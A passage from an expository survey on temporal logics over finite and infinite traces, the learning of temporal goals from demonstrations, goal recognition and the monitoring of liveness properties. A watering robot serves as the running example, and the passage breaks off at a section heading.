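Bauer, Leucker and Schallhart also designed RV-LTL, a four-valued extension of LTL3. It keeps LTL3's "true" and "false" answers. When LTL3 is inconclusive, RV-LTL evaluates the formula as if the record were finished and labels the result "presumably true" or "presumably false". The table compares the readings for the five candidate goals.

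| Candidate goal | LTLf, cut at 11 | LTLf, cut at 12 | Weak view, cut at 12 | Strong view, cut at 12 | RV-LTL, cut at 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Water four times | False | True | True | True | True |
| Water every third step until the season ends | False | False | True | False | Presumably false |
| Water infinitely often | False | True | True | False | Presumably true |
| Harvest some day | False | False | True | False | Presumably false |
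| Water for a while, then stop for good | True | False | True | False | Presumably false |

The robot does nothing in the recording that contradicts any of the five goals, but an observer who used LTLf to rule out candidates at step 12 would reject three of them. The schedule fails only because the season hasn't ended, and the harvest fails only because the plant isn't ripe.

RV-LTL marks these verdicts as provisional, but they still favour some kinds of goal over others. Amjad and colleagues note that the only possible provisional answer is "presumably true" for a safety property and "presumably false" for a guarantee property. An observer who ranked goals by these answers would therefore prefer "never flood the windowsill" to "harvest some day" at every step until the harvest, however long that took, even if the robot had been working towards a harvest from the start.

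For recurrence goals, RV-LTL's provisional answer is as arbitrary as LTLf's. Amjad and colleagues give the example of a light that flashes on and off forever. "On infinitely often" is presumably true if the observation stops while the light is on and presumably false if it stops while the light is off. Intuitively, the pattern supports "presumably true" in both cases, but RV-LTL does not use the pattern.

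The same four answers make more sense when someone can decide to end the process, which an observer who merely stops watching the robot cannot do. In *Monitoring Constraints and Metaconstraints with Temporal Logics on Finite Traces*, De Giacomo, De Masellis and colleagues (2020) use them to monitor business processes, describing a rule as permanently satisfied, temporarily satisfied, permanently violated or temporarily violated. A clerk about to close a case wants to know whether closing it now would leave every rule satisfied, and a clerk who sees "temporarily violated" knows not to close it yet.

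### Which verdicts survive a longer trace

Some formulas depend less on where the trace ends. Artale, Mazzullo and Ozaki (2022), in *First-order Temporal Logic on Finite Traces*, study when conclusions carry over between finite and infinite traces. They borrow the notion of *insensitivity to infiniteness* from work on planning. To test a formula that is true on a finished trace, we extend the trace with an endless tail in which an "end" marker is true and every other basic statement is false, then check whether the formula is still true.

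F harvest passes this test because the longer trace still contains any harvest from the finite part. "Never flood the windowsill" passes because the tail contains no floods. GF water fails because it is true of the finite trace at step 12, but the tail contains no waterings. "The pot is always on the windowsill" also fails, because "the pot is on the windowsill" is false throughout the tail.

The test applies only to processes that end. A real robot may keep going after the camera stops and flood the windowsill at step 13, so passing the test does not make a verdict on a cut-off record safe. Weinhuber and colleagues use a different result that covers this case. If a formula is built from basic statements and their negations using only "and", "or", F, U and strong next, then once a finite trace satisfies it, so does every continuation of that trace, including every infinite one. A verdict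 of "true" is therefore final for these formulas, as is a verdict of "false" for their negations. LTL3 already provides these proofs and refutations. Any other LTLf verdict on an unfinished run may still change.

To translate LTLf into LTL, De Giacomo and Vardi add a statement that is true up to the last step of the finite trace and false forever after. *A note on the reduction from LTLf to LTL* (Duret-Lutz, 2026) calls this statement "alive". GF water then becomes G(alive → F(alive ∧ water)), with the conditions that "alive" is true at the start, eventually becomes false and then stays false. So an observer who applies LTLf to the twelve-step recording in effect assumes that the robot ceased to exist when the camera stopped.

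Duret-Lutz points out that every LTLf formula becomes an obligation property under this translation. In the Manna–Pnueli hierarchy, obligations lie below both recurrence and persistence, so LTLf cannot express a recurrence or persistence goal that is not also an obligation. Duret-Lutz's new version of the translation, built for the Spot library, produces formulas whose form shows that they are obligations, which the older version did not do. Spot can therefore use algorithms specialized for that class.

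### LTLf+: one condition, many cut-offs

The endless series of verdicts on GF water contained information that no single verdict did. Aminof, De Giacomo and colleagues (2024) build a logic on this idea in *LTLf+ and PPLTL+*. An LTLf+ formula specifies how many prefixes of an infinite trace must satisfy a condition Φ on finite traces. The last column of the table uses a single Φ, "the last step is a watering".

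| Φ holds on | Symbol | Class | Result for the robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every prefix | ∀Φ | Safety | G water |
| Some prefix | ∃Φ | Guarantee | F water |
| Infinitely many prefixes | ∀∃Φ | Recurrence | GF water |
| All but finitely many prefixes | ∃∀Φ | Persistence | FG water |

GF water and FG water are equivalent in LTLf because both reduce to this Φ, but the quantifiers distinguish them. In the three-step rhythm, infinitely many prefixes end with watering and infinitely many end with idling, so GF water is true and FG water is false. With "and", "or" and "not", LTLf+ can express every condition that LTL can.

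Aminof and colleagues designed LTLf+ for *synthesis*, the automatic construction of a strategy that satisfies a formula whatever the environment does. For LTL, this usually involves the notoriously difficult step of making a Büchi automaton deterministic, so that it has exactly one move for each possible input. For LTLf+, a deterministic automaton for finite traces is enough. It reads the infinite trace step by step, and its state after n steps shows whether the first n steps satisfy Φ. The formula ∀∃Φ is true if the automaton visits an accepting state infinitely often. For "the last step is a watering", the automaton needs only two states, one for having just watered and one for having just idled.

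The gain is limited to synthesis. LTLf+ synthesis takes doubly exponential time in the worst case, the same as LTLf synthesis, though the automata are easier to handle in practice. Checking whether an LTLf+ formula can be true may take exponential memory, while polynomial memory is enough for LTL.

Aminof and colleagues showed that LTLf+ has the full power of LTL but didn't give a method for translating formulas. Weinhuber and colleagues gave the first such method. It first rewrites the LTL formula into a normal form with at most one alternation between "always" and "eventually", which can make the formula exponentially longer. After that, the translation grows only in proportion to the formula's length. The difficult part is translating the requirement that something taking several steps to complete keeps recurring.

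A pattern can appear in infinitely many prefixes of a robot's behavior without recurring. If the robot waters at step 1, harvests at step 3 and then idles forever, the pattern "water now and harvest at some later step" starts only once, but every prefix of three or more steps contains it. Counting only prefixes that end with the harvest fixes this case, because only the three-step prefix then qualifies. The fix fails if the robot waters only at step 1 and harvests at every step from then on. Infinitely many prefixes then end in a harvest that follows a watering, but it is always the same watering.

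Weinhuber and colleagues solve this by counting a prefix only if its last step completes the pattern from some starting point, for the first time from that starting point. Each starting point then adds at most one prefix, so infinitely many prefixes count exactly when the pattern starts infinitely often. For the robot that harvests endlessly after one watering, only the two-step prefix counts.

This means that any endless goal expressible in LTL can be restated as conditions on finite records plus quantifiers that state how many records satisfy them. An observer can check the conditions at every cut-off so far, but the quantifiers also cover future cut-offs. LTLf+ therefore restores the meaning of GF water without making it easier to confirm.

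### Should the unseen part have an end?

The case for LTLf is strong where tasks end. De Giacomo and colleagues object to infinite traces in business software because each run of a process is expected to reach one of its planned end states. Much of planning is similar. Aminof and colleagues describe an agent that receives a goal, works out a plan, executes it and then turns to the next goal, so a finite trace is the natural object for each goal. LTLf also has practical advantages. Engineers can shrink automata for finite traces to a unique smallest version, and Weinhuber and colleagues report that LTLf synthesis is approaching the scale of model checking, the established technique for verifying designs in industry.

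Amjad and colleagues argue that none of this justifies using LTLf to monitor a system that keeps running. Logics for finite traces describe *completed* traces, while a monitor receives only part of an infinite run. Amjad and colleagues therefore keep the infinite-trace meaning of every formula, as LTL3 does.

Like Amjad and colleagues, De Giacomo and colleagues treat the trace so far as the prefix of a longer, unknown trace, but they assume that the longer trace is finite. Whether the run ends is a fact about the system being watched, which no logic can determine. If the robot's run will end at some unknown time, GF water means that the robot waters at the last step. If the run is endless, it means that the robot never stops watering for good. In both cases, the record up to step 12 doesn't settle whether the robot will meet the goal.

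Monitoring is harder when runs can be either finite or infinite. Amjad and colleagues discuss work by Aceto and others which shows that, in this setting, the only conditions guaranteed a verdict on every trace are the one that is always true and the one that is always false. A goal such as "harvest within 200 steps" therefore loses its guarantee. If the robot's run ends silently at step 50 without a harvest, the goal has failed, but the monitor cannot distinguish a run that has ended from one whose next step is late. A visible sign of the end, such as a shutdown message, would restore the verdict.

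For an observer who wants to know whether an agent has an aim with no end date, Amjad and colleagues have the better argument, because LTLf has no formula for such an aim. Their argument holds even though every real robot eventually breaks down, because a machine with a limited life may still pursue an aim that has no end date.

LTLf can still describe a steady habit if the observer sets a numerical limit. "Never idle three steps in a row", or G ¬(idle ∧ X idle ∧ XX idle), is true of the recording wherever it stops. This hypothesis is riskier than GF water because three idle steps in a row would refute it, and the observer needs some basis for choosing the number. Algorithms that learn LTLf formulas from demonstrations can find a condition like this one, but they cannot find the never-ending goal behind it.

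## Learning temporal goals from demonstrations

So far, someone has had to supply the candidate goals for the watering robot, but learning algorithms can search for candidates themselves. They take examples of behavior and return a temporal formula that fits them, or a ranked list of formulas. Most of these algorithms interpret formulas over finite traces, as LTLf does, which limits the goals they can find.

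### The smallest formula that fits

In *passive learning*, the algorithm receives only a fixed set of traces. The positive examples satisfy the unknown formula and the negative examples violate it. Neider and Roy (2025), in *What is Formal Verification without Specifications?*, define the task as finding a smallest formula that is true of every positive example and false of every negative one. A formula's size is the number of operators and basic statements in it, so GF water has size 3.

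The task is trivial if the formula can be any size. Suppose the twelve-step recording is the positive example, and the negative example comes from a faulty robot that waters at step 3 and never again. The two recordings first differ at step 6, so XXXXX water ("water at step 6") separates them. Neider and Roy describe this construction, which works for any number of examples. They object that the resulting formula only lists differences and misses the temporal pattern.

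The smallest formulas that separate the two recordings are GF water and FG water. On an infinite trace, both would imply endless watering, but on a finite trace, such as these twelve steps, they mean only that the robot waters at the last step. If both recordings stop one step earlier, neither formula separates them, and the smallest formulas that do have size 5, such as XXXF water ("water at some point after step 3"). An observer who reads a learned LTLf formula as a statement about infinite traces may therefore mistake an effect of when the recording stopped for evidence of an endless goal.

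Neider and Roy describe three main ways to search. One translates the question "is there a consistent formula of size n?" into a logic puzzle for a general-purpose solver, starting at n = 1 and increasing n until the solver finds one. Another lists formulas in order of size, and a third uses neural networks to find promising formulas. *LTLf Learning Meets Boolean Set Cover* (Bathie, Fijalkow and colleagues, 2025) explains a shortcut for listing formulas. For each formula, the program stores a table of its truth values at every step of every example, and if two formulas have the same table, it keeps only one. GF water and FG water have the same table for any set of finite traces, so the program discards one of them before it returns an answer.

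The search is hard because the number of formulas grows exponentially with their size. Mascle, Fijalkow and Lagarde (2023), in *Learning temporal formulas from examples is hard*, consider formulas without "not" or "until". If each step is one of two letters, such as "water" and "idle", their upper bound on the number of formulas is about 22,000 for size 3 and 300 trillion for size 10. They prove that learning is NP-complete if the allowed operators include "next" with "and", "next" with "or", "eventually" with "and", or "always" with "or". If the operators include none of these pairs and the set of letters is fixed, the task can be solved in polynomial time. *Learning Temporal Properties is NP-hard* (2023) extends the hardness result to full LTL.

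Programs can still solve many practical cases. Bathie and colleagues' tool, BOLT, lists all formulas up to about size 8 and combines them with "and" and "or". It was more than 100 times faster than the previous best tools on over 70 percent of benchmark tasks. Scarlet, one of those older tools, was unreliable for formulas above size 15, and even "water four times", as written in the table of candidate goals, has size 14.

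Recordings may also contain errors. In *Learning Linear Temporal Specifications from Demonstrations with Uncertainty*, Fahim, Lagoa and Meira-Góes (2026) replace each recorded trace with the group of all traces that differ from it in at most k entries, and require the formula to fit at least one trace in each group. If the robot's recording may contain one wrong entry about watering, its group has thirteen traces, each twelve steps long. The method therefore allows for errors in the recorded steps, but not for steps after the camera stopped.

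### Positive examples alone

An observer of the watering robot has only positive examples, because the robot's behavior presumably fits its goal and nobody has provided runs labeled as failures. Neider and Roy call learning from positive examples alone ill-posed, because the smallest formula that fits any such set is "true", which excludes nothing. One remedy, which they credit to Roy and others, is to set a maximum size and look for a formula that fits the examples such that no logically stronger formula within that size also fits. But if the maximum is large enough, the strongest formula describes the recording step by step.

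E. Mark Gold showed in 1967 that the difficulty is more general. Gold's learner receives one example after another and may revise its guess each time. It *identifies* a language (a set of finite strings) in the limit if its guesses eventually settle on a correct description. *Identifying languages* (de la Higuera, 2014) quotes Gold's observation that such a learner can guarantee being wrong only finitely often. Gold proved that no learner can identify in the limit, from positive examples alone, every language in a class that contains all finite languages and at least one infinite language.

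The same argument works for rules about watering. Suppose the robot completes one run each day, and its rule is either "water at most n times a day" for some number n, or "water as often as you like". A teacher shows the learner runs with at most one watering until the learner guesses "at most once", which it must eventually do if it can identify that rule. The teacher then shows runs with at most two waterings until the learner guesses "at most twice", and continues this way, making sure every possible run eventually appears. The learner sees a complete set of examples for "as often as you like" but never stops changing its guess.

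Negative examples solve this problem. If the rule is "at most once", a run with two waterings that the teacher labels as wrong refutes all the looser rules together. With both kinds of example, Gold's learner can go through a list of all hypotheses and always guess the first one that fits. Only finitely many wrong hypotheses come before the right one, and each is eventually refuted by an example, so the learner settles on the right one. If the list contains LTLf formulas in order of size, this means always guessing a smallest consistent formula. The method works for LTLf because every finite trace either satisfies or violates the formula. Under the usual semantics over infinite traces, the twelve-step recording neither satisfies nor violates GF water, so nobody could label it correctly.

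### Examples that never end

A teacher could instead label prefixes according to their possible continuations. A positive label could mean that some continuation satisfies the condition, or that every continuation does, and a negative label has two similar readings. In *Inference of Omega-Languages from Prefixes*, de la Higuera and Janodet (2001) prove that no learner can identify all conditions recognized by Büchi automata from such labels, whichever reading the teacher uses. For example, no prefix proves or refutes GF water or FG ¬water, so every prefix gets the same label under both conditions. Safety properties recognized by these automata are identifiable, and de la Higuera and Janodet show that no larger class is.

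Another option is to use infinite traces with finite descriptions. An *ultimately periodic* trace, or loop for short, consists of a finite opening part followed by a finite block that repeats forever. Any two different conditions recognized by Büchi automata disagree on at least one loop. For example, repeating "idle, idle, water" forever satisfies GF water but not FG water. Gold's method of going through a list therefore works again if a teacher labels loops.

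It may need a great deal of data, however. In *Polynomial Identification of ω-Automata*, Angluin, Fisman and Shoval (2022) prove that polynomial time and data are not enough to learn nondeterministic automata of the standard types. They are enough for deterministic automata in which two pasts lead to different states only if the difference between them matters to the future. GF water is not in this class if the automaton marks states, as Büchi automata usually do. No difference in the past matters to GF water, so its automaton would have only one state and would accept either every trace or none.

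Loops don't help someone who only watches the robot. Writing its twelve steps as "idle, idle, water" repeated forever assumes that the robot never stops, which is what the observer wants to find out. Loops are legitimate data when they come from someone who knows the program. *Characterizing LTL Formulas by Examples* (ten Cate, Fisman and Ohayon, 2026) mentions that when a finite-state system violates its specification, verification software can extract a loop from it.

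### What a finite set of examples can single out

Gold's learner may need any number of examples before its guesses stop changing. Ten Cate and colleagues study a stricter requirement, that a finite set of labeled examples must rule out every formula in a class except the correct one and its equivalents. For example, in the class of formulas that use only "and" and "next", three two-step examples are enough to identify "water at the first two steps", or water ∧ X water. "Water, water" is positive, while "idle, water" and "water, idle" are negative. If the class also includes formulas with "or", these examples are no longer enough, because "water at the first two steps, or harvest at the first step" fits them too.

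Ten Cate and colleagues determine which sets of operators always allow such a characterization when traces are finite and there are at least two basic statements. They find six maximal sets, none of which includes "until". One includes "and", one includes "or", and four include neither.

One of the six consists of "eventually", "not" and the constants "true" and "false". This is enough to write GF water, since "always" means "not eventually not". But the set works only because its formulas can express so little about a finite trace. Apart from the constants, they can express only eight conditions on watering: that the robot waters, or that it idles, at the first step, the last step, some step or every step. GF water means that the robot waters at the last step.

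In another of their examples, which matters more for long-term goals, no finite set of finite traces can distinguish F harvest ("harvest some day") from all the goals of the form "harvest within n steps". If n is at least the length of the longest example, the goal with the deadline fits whenever F harvest does. Infinite traces don't help, because the first harvest in each positive example comes at some definite step, and a deadline after the latest of these steps fits all the examples. The examples can therefore rule out early deadlines but not every deadline.

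ten Cate and colleagues get around this with two unusual kinds of example. A *transfinite* trace continues after an infinite stretch, so it can contain endless idling followed by a harvest. This satisfies F harvest and violates every deadline. A *schematic* example is a pattern such as "any number of idle steps, then a harvest", which stands for infinitely many finite traces. A teacher who knows the goal can write down such a pattern, but a camera can't record one.

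A learner that prefers small formulas will still choose F harvest ("eventually harvest"), which has size 2, over "harvest within 200 steps", which has size 598 when written with "next" and "or". ten Cate and colleagues prove that, for a suitable learner, every LTL formula has a finite sample after which further correct examples never change the learner's answer. However, the preference for F harvest depends on the notation. In parametric LTL, a variant they mention, "eventually" can carry a number of steps, so the two goals have nearly the same size. An observer who concludes that the robot has no deadline because "eventually" is shorter to write is relying on a choice of notation that the recording doesn't support.

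### Templates and the size principle

Probabilistic methods rank goals instead of returning just one. Shah, Kamath and colleagues (2019), in *Supervised Bayesian Specification Inference from Demonstrations*, build candidate goals from three templates joined by "and":

- **Global conditions**, G p, such as "never flood the windowsill".
- **Eventual conditions**, q → F p, such as "if the plant is alive at the start, harvest some day".
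- **Ordering conditions**, q → (¬b U a), such as "if there is fertilizer, do not harvest until you have fertilized".

The method first assigns each candidate a prior probability. In the experiments, each possible global or eventual condition had an independent 80 percent chance of being included, and one of three random procedures generated the orderings. The method then uses Bayes' theorem to combine the prior with the *likelihood*, the probability of the demonstrations if the candidate is the true goal.

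Shah and colleagues use a simple rule for the likelihood because they don't assume a model of the demonstrator. A candidate with N conditions has 2ᴺ possible combinations of true and false, and the rule treats these as equally likely by chance. A demonstration that satisfies all the conditions therefore contributes a factor of 2ᴺ to the candidate's likelihood. If one candidate is "never flood, and harvest some day" and another adds "fertilize first", each demonstration that satisfies both candidates doubles the odds of the longer one, so ten of them multiply the odds by 1,024. A demonstration that breaks a condition greatly reduces the candidate's likelihood.

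This is a version of the *size principle* from cognitive science. When the data fit two hypotheses, the more restrictive one gains more support, because the data would be less likely to fit it by chance. The principle counteracts the pull towards the trivial formula "true", which any behavior satisfies. When Shah and colleagues replaced their rule with one that gives equal credit to every satisfied candidate, the method put more weight on simple formulas that specified little about the task.

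They also tested the method on 71 demonstrations of setting a dinner table, in which people placed up to eight pieces without touching a centerpiece. With one of the priors, the correct specification was always among the top five candidates. With another, which favored long chains of orderings, the top candidate after all 71 demonstrations wrongly required the fork to be placed before the spoon. People usually followed that order, but in four demonstrations they did not.

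None of the three templates can express recurrence. *Interactive Robot Training for Non-Markov Tasks* (Shah, Wadhwania and Shah, 2020), a follow-up paper in which the robot can ask its teacher questions, states that all the candidate formulas are obligations in Manna and Pnueli's hierarchy. Adding GF water as a fourth template would not help much. Under finite-trace semantics, it would double a candidate's likelihood whenever a demonstration happened to end with watering. If it instead counted as satisfied until proven false, it would double the likelihood after every demonstration, even though no demonstration could violate it. Counting conditions is a reasonable measure of restrictiveness only if each condition excludes some of the demonstrations that could have occurred.

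### Doing better than random actions

In *Learning Task Specifications from Demonstrations*, Vazquez-Chanlatte, Jha and colleagues (2017) measure how restrictive a candidate goal is by r, the probability that uniformly random actions satisfy it. They compare r with s, the share of demonstrations that satisfy the goal. They assume that the demonstrator succeeds with probability s and acts as randomly as that success rate allows. This is the principle of *maximum entropy*, which adds no assumptions beyond the success rate.

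Under this assumption, a demonstration that satisfies the goal is s/r times as probable as it would be under random actions, and one that violates it is (1 − s)/(1 − r) times as probable. Multiplying these factors gives the ratio for the full set of demonstrations. If the demonstrator succeeds in nine out of ten runs (s = 0.9) and random actions succeed half the time (r = 0.5), the ten runs are 1.8⁹ × 0.2, or about 40, times as probable as under random actions. Candidate goals with s below r are excluded, since a demonstrator who is trying to satisfy the goal should do at least as well as chance.

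Suppose that the watering robot, when acting at random, flips a fair coin at each step and waters on heads. For any condition that the twelve-step recording satisfies, s is 1, so the factor is 1/r.

| Condition on the twelve steps | Probability under coin flips | Factor |
|---|---|---|
| Water at steps 3, 6, 9 and 12 and at no other | 1/4,096 | 4,096 |
| Never water two steps in a row | 377/4,096 | 10.9 |
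| Never idle three steps in a row | 1,705/4,096 | 2.4 |
| Water at least four times | 3,797/4,096 | 1.08 |

The first condition easily scores highest because only the recorded behavior satisfies it. Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues prove that when the same demonstrations satisfy several nested candidates, the narrowest always scores highest. The result therefore depends heavily on which candidates the observer includes. In their experiment, a robot on a grid already had rules to reach a charging tile and avoid lava. From five demonstrations and a pool of 930 candidates, the method recovered exactly the missing rule, which was not to recharge while wet. If the pool had also contained "do exactly what the demonstrator did", that candidate would have scored higher.

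All traces in this method have the same fixed length, and every candidate goal must be decidable within that length. Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues leave goals over an infinite horizon to future work. We can still calculate the effect of adding GF water (visit water infinitely often) to the candidates.

### The evidence for watering infinitely often

If the robot keeps flipping the fair coin forever, the probability that it idles for the m steps right after a given step n is 2⁻ᵐ, which approaches 0 as m grows. So the probability that it never waters after step n is 0. FG ¬water means that, for at least one n, the robot never waters after step n. There are countably many such events, each with probability 0, so FG ¬water has probability 0 and its negation, GF water, has probability 1.

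Now assume that GF water is true and calculate the probability of the recording:

P(recording | GF water) = P(recording and GF water) / P(GF water) = (1/4,096) / 1 = 1/4,096

The recording has the same probability without the assumption, so the *Bayes factor*, the ratio of the data's probabilities under the two hypotheses, is exactly 1. The same calculation works for a prefix of any length, and for a biased coin as long as watering has some fixed probability above 0. Neither a million recorded waterings nor a million idle steps would be evidence for or against GF water.

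The calculation assumes only that GF water is true of the trace, not that the robot aims at it. A robot with that aim might act differently from one that flips coins, so evidence for a recurrence goal has to come from a model of how an agent with that goal acts. Suppose such a robot follows the three-step rhythm and makes the right choice at each step with probability 0.9. The probability that it produces the recording is then 0.9¹², or 0.28, about 1,160 times the probability under coin flips.

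But this evidence for the rhythm doesn't support the claim that the robot aims to follow it forever. If the season lasts at least twelve steps, a robot that follows the same rhythm equally accurately until the season ends also produces the recording with probability 0.28. The Bayes factor between the seasonal robot and the endless one is therefore 1 again. The observer could tell them apart only with a model in which the two goals lead to different behavior during the recording.

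### Recognizing goals from part of a run

Research on *goal recognition* does use a model of how agents act. *Zero-Shot Goal Recognition with Large Language Models* (2026) defines the task as inferring an agent's goal from a partial sequence of its actions. The observer receives a list of possible goals that includes the true one, and ranks them or assigns each a probability. Most earlier work considered only goals about the final state. In *Temporally Extended Goal Recognition in Fully Observable Non-Deterministic Domain Models*, Pereira, Fuggitti and colleagues (2023) extend goal recognition to goals about the order and timing of events, in settings where the same action can have different outcomes.

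For each candidate goal, a planning program computes a policy that achieves it. The recognizer lists the runs this policy could produce and checks where the observed actions occur in them. An action counts in favor of a goal if it usually occurs only a few steps before the goal is reached, and strongly against the goal if it occurs in none of the runs. The recognizer turns the resulting scores into probabilities.

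Pereira and colleagues tested this in six simulated domains, including logistics and a household robot that tidies up. Each problem had four or five candidate goals on average. The table shows how often the recognizer identified the true goal when given a tenth of the actions and when given all of them.

| Type of goal | 10% of actions | 100% of actions |
|---|---|---|
| Achieve p some day | 74% | 95% |
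| Achieve p, and q after it | 68% | 94% |
| Keep p true until q | 79% | 97% |
| End with p, having achieved q at some point | 73% | 97% |
| End with p, with no q since r | 76% | 94% |

These results are impressive for the second and third types, where a tenth of the actions was only about two actions. However, the observed actions were selected from anywhere in a finished run, with gaps between them, whereas an observer whose recording stops early has only the opening actions. In a separate test, the recognizer received the actions one by one from the start and updated its ranking after each. On average, the true goal ranked first for more than 58 percent of the run, with the exact share depending on the type of goal, and the early steps were often the hardest.

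The scoring rule also favors nearby goals. In one of Pereira and colleagues' examples, a car may be heading for any of three destinations. After two observed actions, the recognizer gives the true destination a probability of 0.52, a more distant one 0.48, and the third almost zero. Both actions lie on possible routes to either of the first two destinations, and the true one scores higher because it is fewer steps away. If the car had been heading for the more distant one, the same two actions would have produced the same ranking, which would have been wrong.

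Pereira and colleagues did not test recurrence goals, and their method could not represent them. Their formulas describe finite traces, and every successful run ends when the agent achieves its goal. The recognizer also ignores runs that go around a loop more than once, since they reason that repeating an action doesn't change the distance to the goal. But if a robot's goal is to keep watering, the recognizer needs to explain that repetition.

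## Assumptions that license conclusions about endless behavior

Repetition can prove that the robot will water infinitely often if the observer knows enough about the robot. Suppose the recording also includes soil moisture. At step 1 the soil is damp and the robot idles, at step 2 the soil is dry and the robot idles, and at step 3 the soil is wet and the robot waters. Step 4 is identical to step 1. If each state completely determines the next, these three steps repeat forever, and the robot waters every third step. Four steps then prove GF water, which no prefix can prove without an assumption about the robot.

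### When a state comes round again

The argument assumes that the system is deterministic (each state has exactly one successor), that it is closed (nothing outside can change its course), and that the observer sees the whole state. If the system also has at most N states, the observer knows how long to wait, because any N + 1 steps must include some state twice. This limit even makes F harvest refutable, because the system visits every state it will ever visit within its first N steps, so a robot that has not harvested by then never will.

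Engineers use a version of this argument to check designs. *Liveness Checking as Safety Checking* (Biere, Artho and Schuppan, 2002) starts from the fact that if a finite system can avoid a harvest forever, it can do so by entering a loop. The method saves one state and compares later states with it. If the saved state returns and there has been no harvest, the design is faulty. The method doesn't require determinism, because a designer wants to know whether the system *can* fail. When a state has two possible successors, its return shows that the robot can repeat the loop forever, but not that it will.

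The system also has to be closed, meaning that nothing outside it can affect its behavior. *Model-checking Driven Black-box Testing Algorithms for Systems with Unspecified Components* describes a program that goes round a loop three times before a component it communicates with forces it out. A gardener who turned off the tap at step 13 would interrupt the watering robot in the same way.

If N is small, the observer doesn't need to see the whole state. Suppose the camera shows only whether the water is running, and the robot is a deterministic closed system with at most twelve states. It must return to an earlier state by step 13, so it is already on its loop by step 12. It watered at step 12, so it will water infinitely often.

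The proof fails if the robot has thirteen states, because it could use one for each recorded step and the thirteenth to idle forever. Four on/off memory cells allow sixteen states. With 64 cells, or eight bytes, a robot that changes state once a second could run for about 585 billion years without repeating a state. Every real robot has finitely many states, but this helps only if the number is small.

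### Replacing "eventually" with a deadline

Another option, *bounded liveness*, replaces "eventually" with "within k steps". A record of 200 steps either proves or refutes "harvest within 200 steps". For the Mars robot, "whenever the fuel runs low, refuel within 50 steps" is a safety property, so a record can refute it but never prove it. The same is true of the bounded version of GF water, "at every step, the next watering is at most k steps away".

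*Time for Timed Monitorability* (Grosen, Kauffman and colleagues, 2025) studies deadlines measured in real time. A monitor can never reach a verdict on "every request is eventually granted", but it can detect a violation of "every request is answered within 745 ms". Grosen and colleagues also show how to calculate the earliest time at which a verdict is possible, if a deterministic automaton describes the condition. For example, a recording shorter than 300 steps can refute "harvest within 200 steps and don't flood the windowsill in the first 300", but can't confirm it.

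k is often hard to choose. Kupferman, Piterman and Vardi explain in *From Liveness to Promptness* that designers often write "eventually" because they don't know the number. It may depend on a system nobody has built yet, or be too large to handle. The number of states sometimes provides a deadline. If every run of an N-state system eventually harvests, every run does so within N steps, because a longer wait would contain a loop that the system could repeat forever without harvesting.

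For persistence, a single deadline that covers all runs may not exist. Suppose a robot keeps the pot in the sun at every step except possibly one, when it moves the pot into the shade. Every run satisfies FG sun (from some point on, the pot stays in the sun), but for any deadline, there is a run in which the step in the shade comes later.

A missed deadline also doesn't refute the original goal. If k is 100 and the robot waters again after 110 idle steps, it has broken the deadline but may still water infinitely often. The observer needs a separate reason to think the deadline is part of the goal, such as knowing the plant dies after 100 dry steps.

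Leaving the bound unspecified doesn't help either. *Leveraging the Power of Graph Algorithms* (2022) distinguishes bounded liveness from *finitary* liveness, which requires only that some bound exists. A robot that waters at steps 3, 30, 300, 3,000 and so on satisfies GF water but not the finitary version, because its gaps grow without limit. But any finite record has a longest gap, so no finite record can refute the finitary version. For a single event, requiring that some bound exists adds nothing because, as Kupferman and colleagues note, a trace that contains a harvest contains it within some number of steps.

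### Fischer's monitor

A *Markov chain* is a random process in which the probabilities for the next state depend only on the current state. Fischer assumes that the observed system is an unknown Markov chain with finitely many states and that the observer sees the full state at each step. The observer doesn't know how many states there are, but does know a lower bound p_min > 0 on the probability of every possible transition.

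With probability 1, a run of such a chain ends up in a *final loop*, a set of states that the run can never leave and in which every state can be reached from every other. The run then visits each of these states infinitely often, so GF water is true if and only if the final loop includes a watering state. The observer only has to judge whether the states now repeating are the final loop.

To reach a verdict, the monitor builds a chain from the recorded states and transitions, and sets each transition's probability to the relative frequency with which the system took it. Fischer proves that this chain makes the record more probable than any other chain does, except those that differ only by adding unreachable states. The chain has exactly one final loop, so its continuations satisfy a given LTL formula with probability 0 or 1, and the monitor outputs "false" or "true" respectively. For formulas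 more complicated than GF water, the monitor also tracks the state of an automaton for the formula. If the last recorded state is new, the monitor has no data on what follows it and usually outputs "?".

The monitor also reports its confidence, which is a *likelihood ratio*. It compares the probability of the record under the best chain with its probability under the best rival chain for which the verdict could be wrong. Any such rival needs an exit from the supposed final loop, with probability at least p_min. The exit does the least damage to the rival if it leads out of the least-visited state. If the system has left that state m times without taking the exit, the exit lowers the probability of the record by a factor of at least (1 − p_min)ᵐ. The confidence is therefore

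(1 / (1 − p_min))ᵐ

| p_min | m = 3 | m = 300 | m = 3,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1.03 | 20 | 12 trillion |
| 0.001 | 1.003 | 1.35 | 20 |
| 0.0001 | 1.0003 | 1.03 | 1.35 |

In the twelve-step recording with soil moisture, the robot leaves the watering state three times, so m is 3. The verdict on GF water is "true", but with p_min = 0.01 the confidence is 1.03, which is almost no evidence. Reaching a confidence of 20 would take 901 steps, or about 9,000 with p_min = 0.001. If p_min is above one half, no state can have two successors, so the chain is deterministic and the repeated-state argument applies.

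If p_min can be arbitrarily small, no record is long enough to give confidence. Suppose the rival chain has an exit that the robot takes with probability c in each round. A record of m rounds is then (1 − c)ᵐ times as probable as under the best chain, and this factor approaches 1 as c approaches 0. For example, an exit with probability 0.00001 makes a record of 300 rounds only 0.3 percent less probable. Yet the robot would eventually take that exit with probability 1, and if it led to a state where the robot idles forever, GF water would be false.

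An earlier paper, *Faster Statistical Model Checking for Unbounded Temporal Properties* (Daca, Henzinger and colleagues, 2015), used p_min to decide when to stop a simulation. With p_min = 0.01, if the system visits every state of a set about 500 times without leaving the set, the chance of having missed an exit is below 1 percent. Daca and colleagues note that p_min is often known for chemical reactions, or can be read from a model's description. The observer of the watering robot can't get p_min in either way.

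An observer who keeps checking a run may see many loops that look final before the run reaches its actual final loop, and could wrongly accept any of them. Daca and colleagues therefore require more visits each time a new candidate loop appears, which limits the total probability of error.

Fischer tested the new monitor on simulated chains in which a run has a probability of about 0.58 of visiting a certain state infinitely often, and otherwise eventually stops visiting it. One method of estimating this probability checked 100 runs at a fixed length, while the other followed each run until the confidence reached 100. For the same total number of steps, the second method was much more accurate when the loops were small. When the loops were large, it used so many steps on each run that it could examine only a few runs.

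### Starting again instead of knowing p_min

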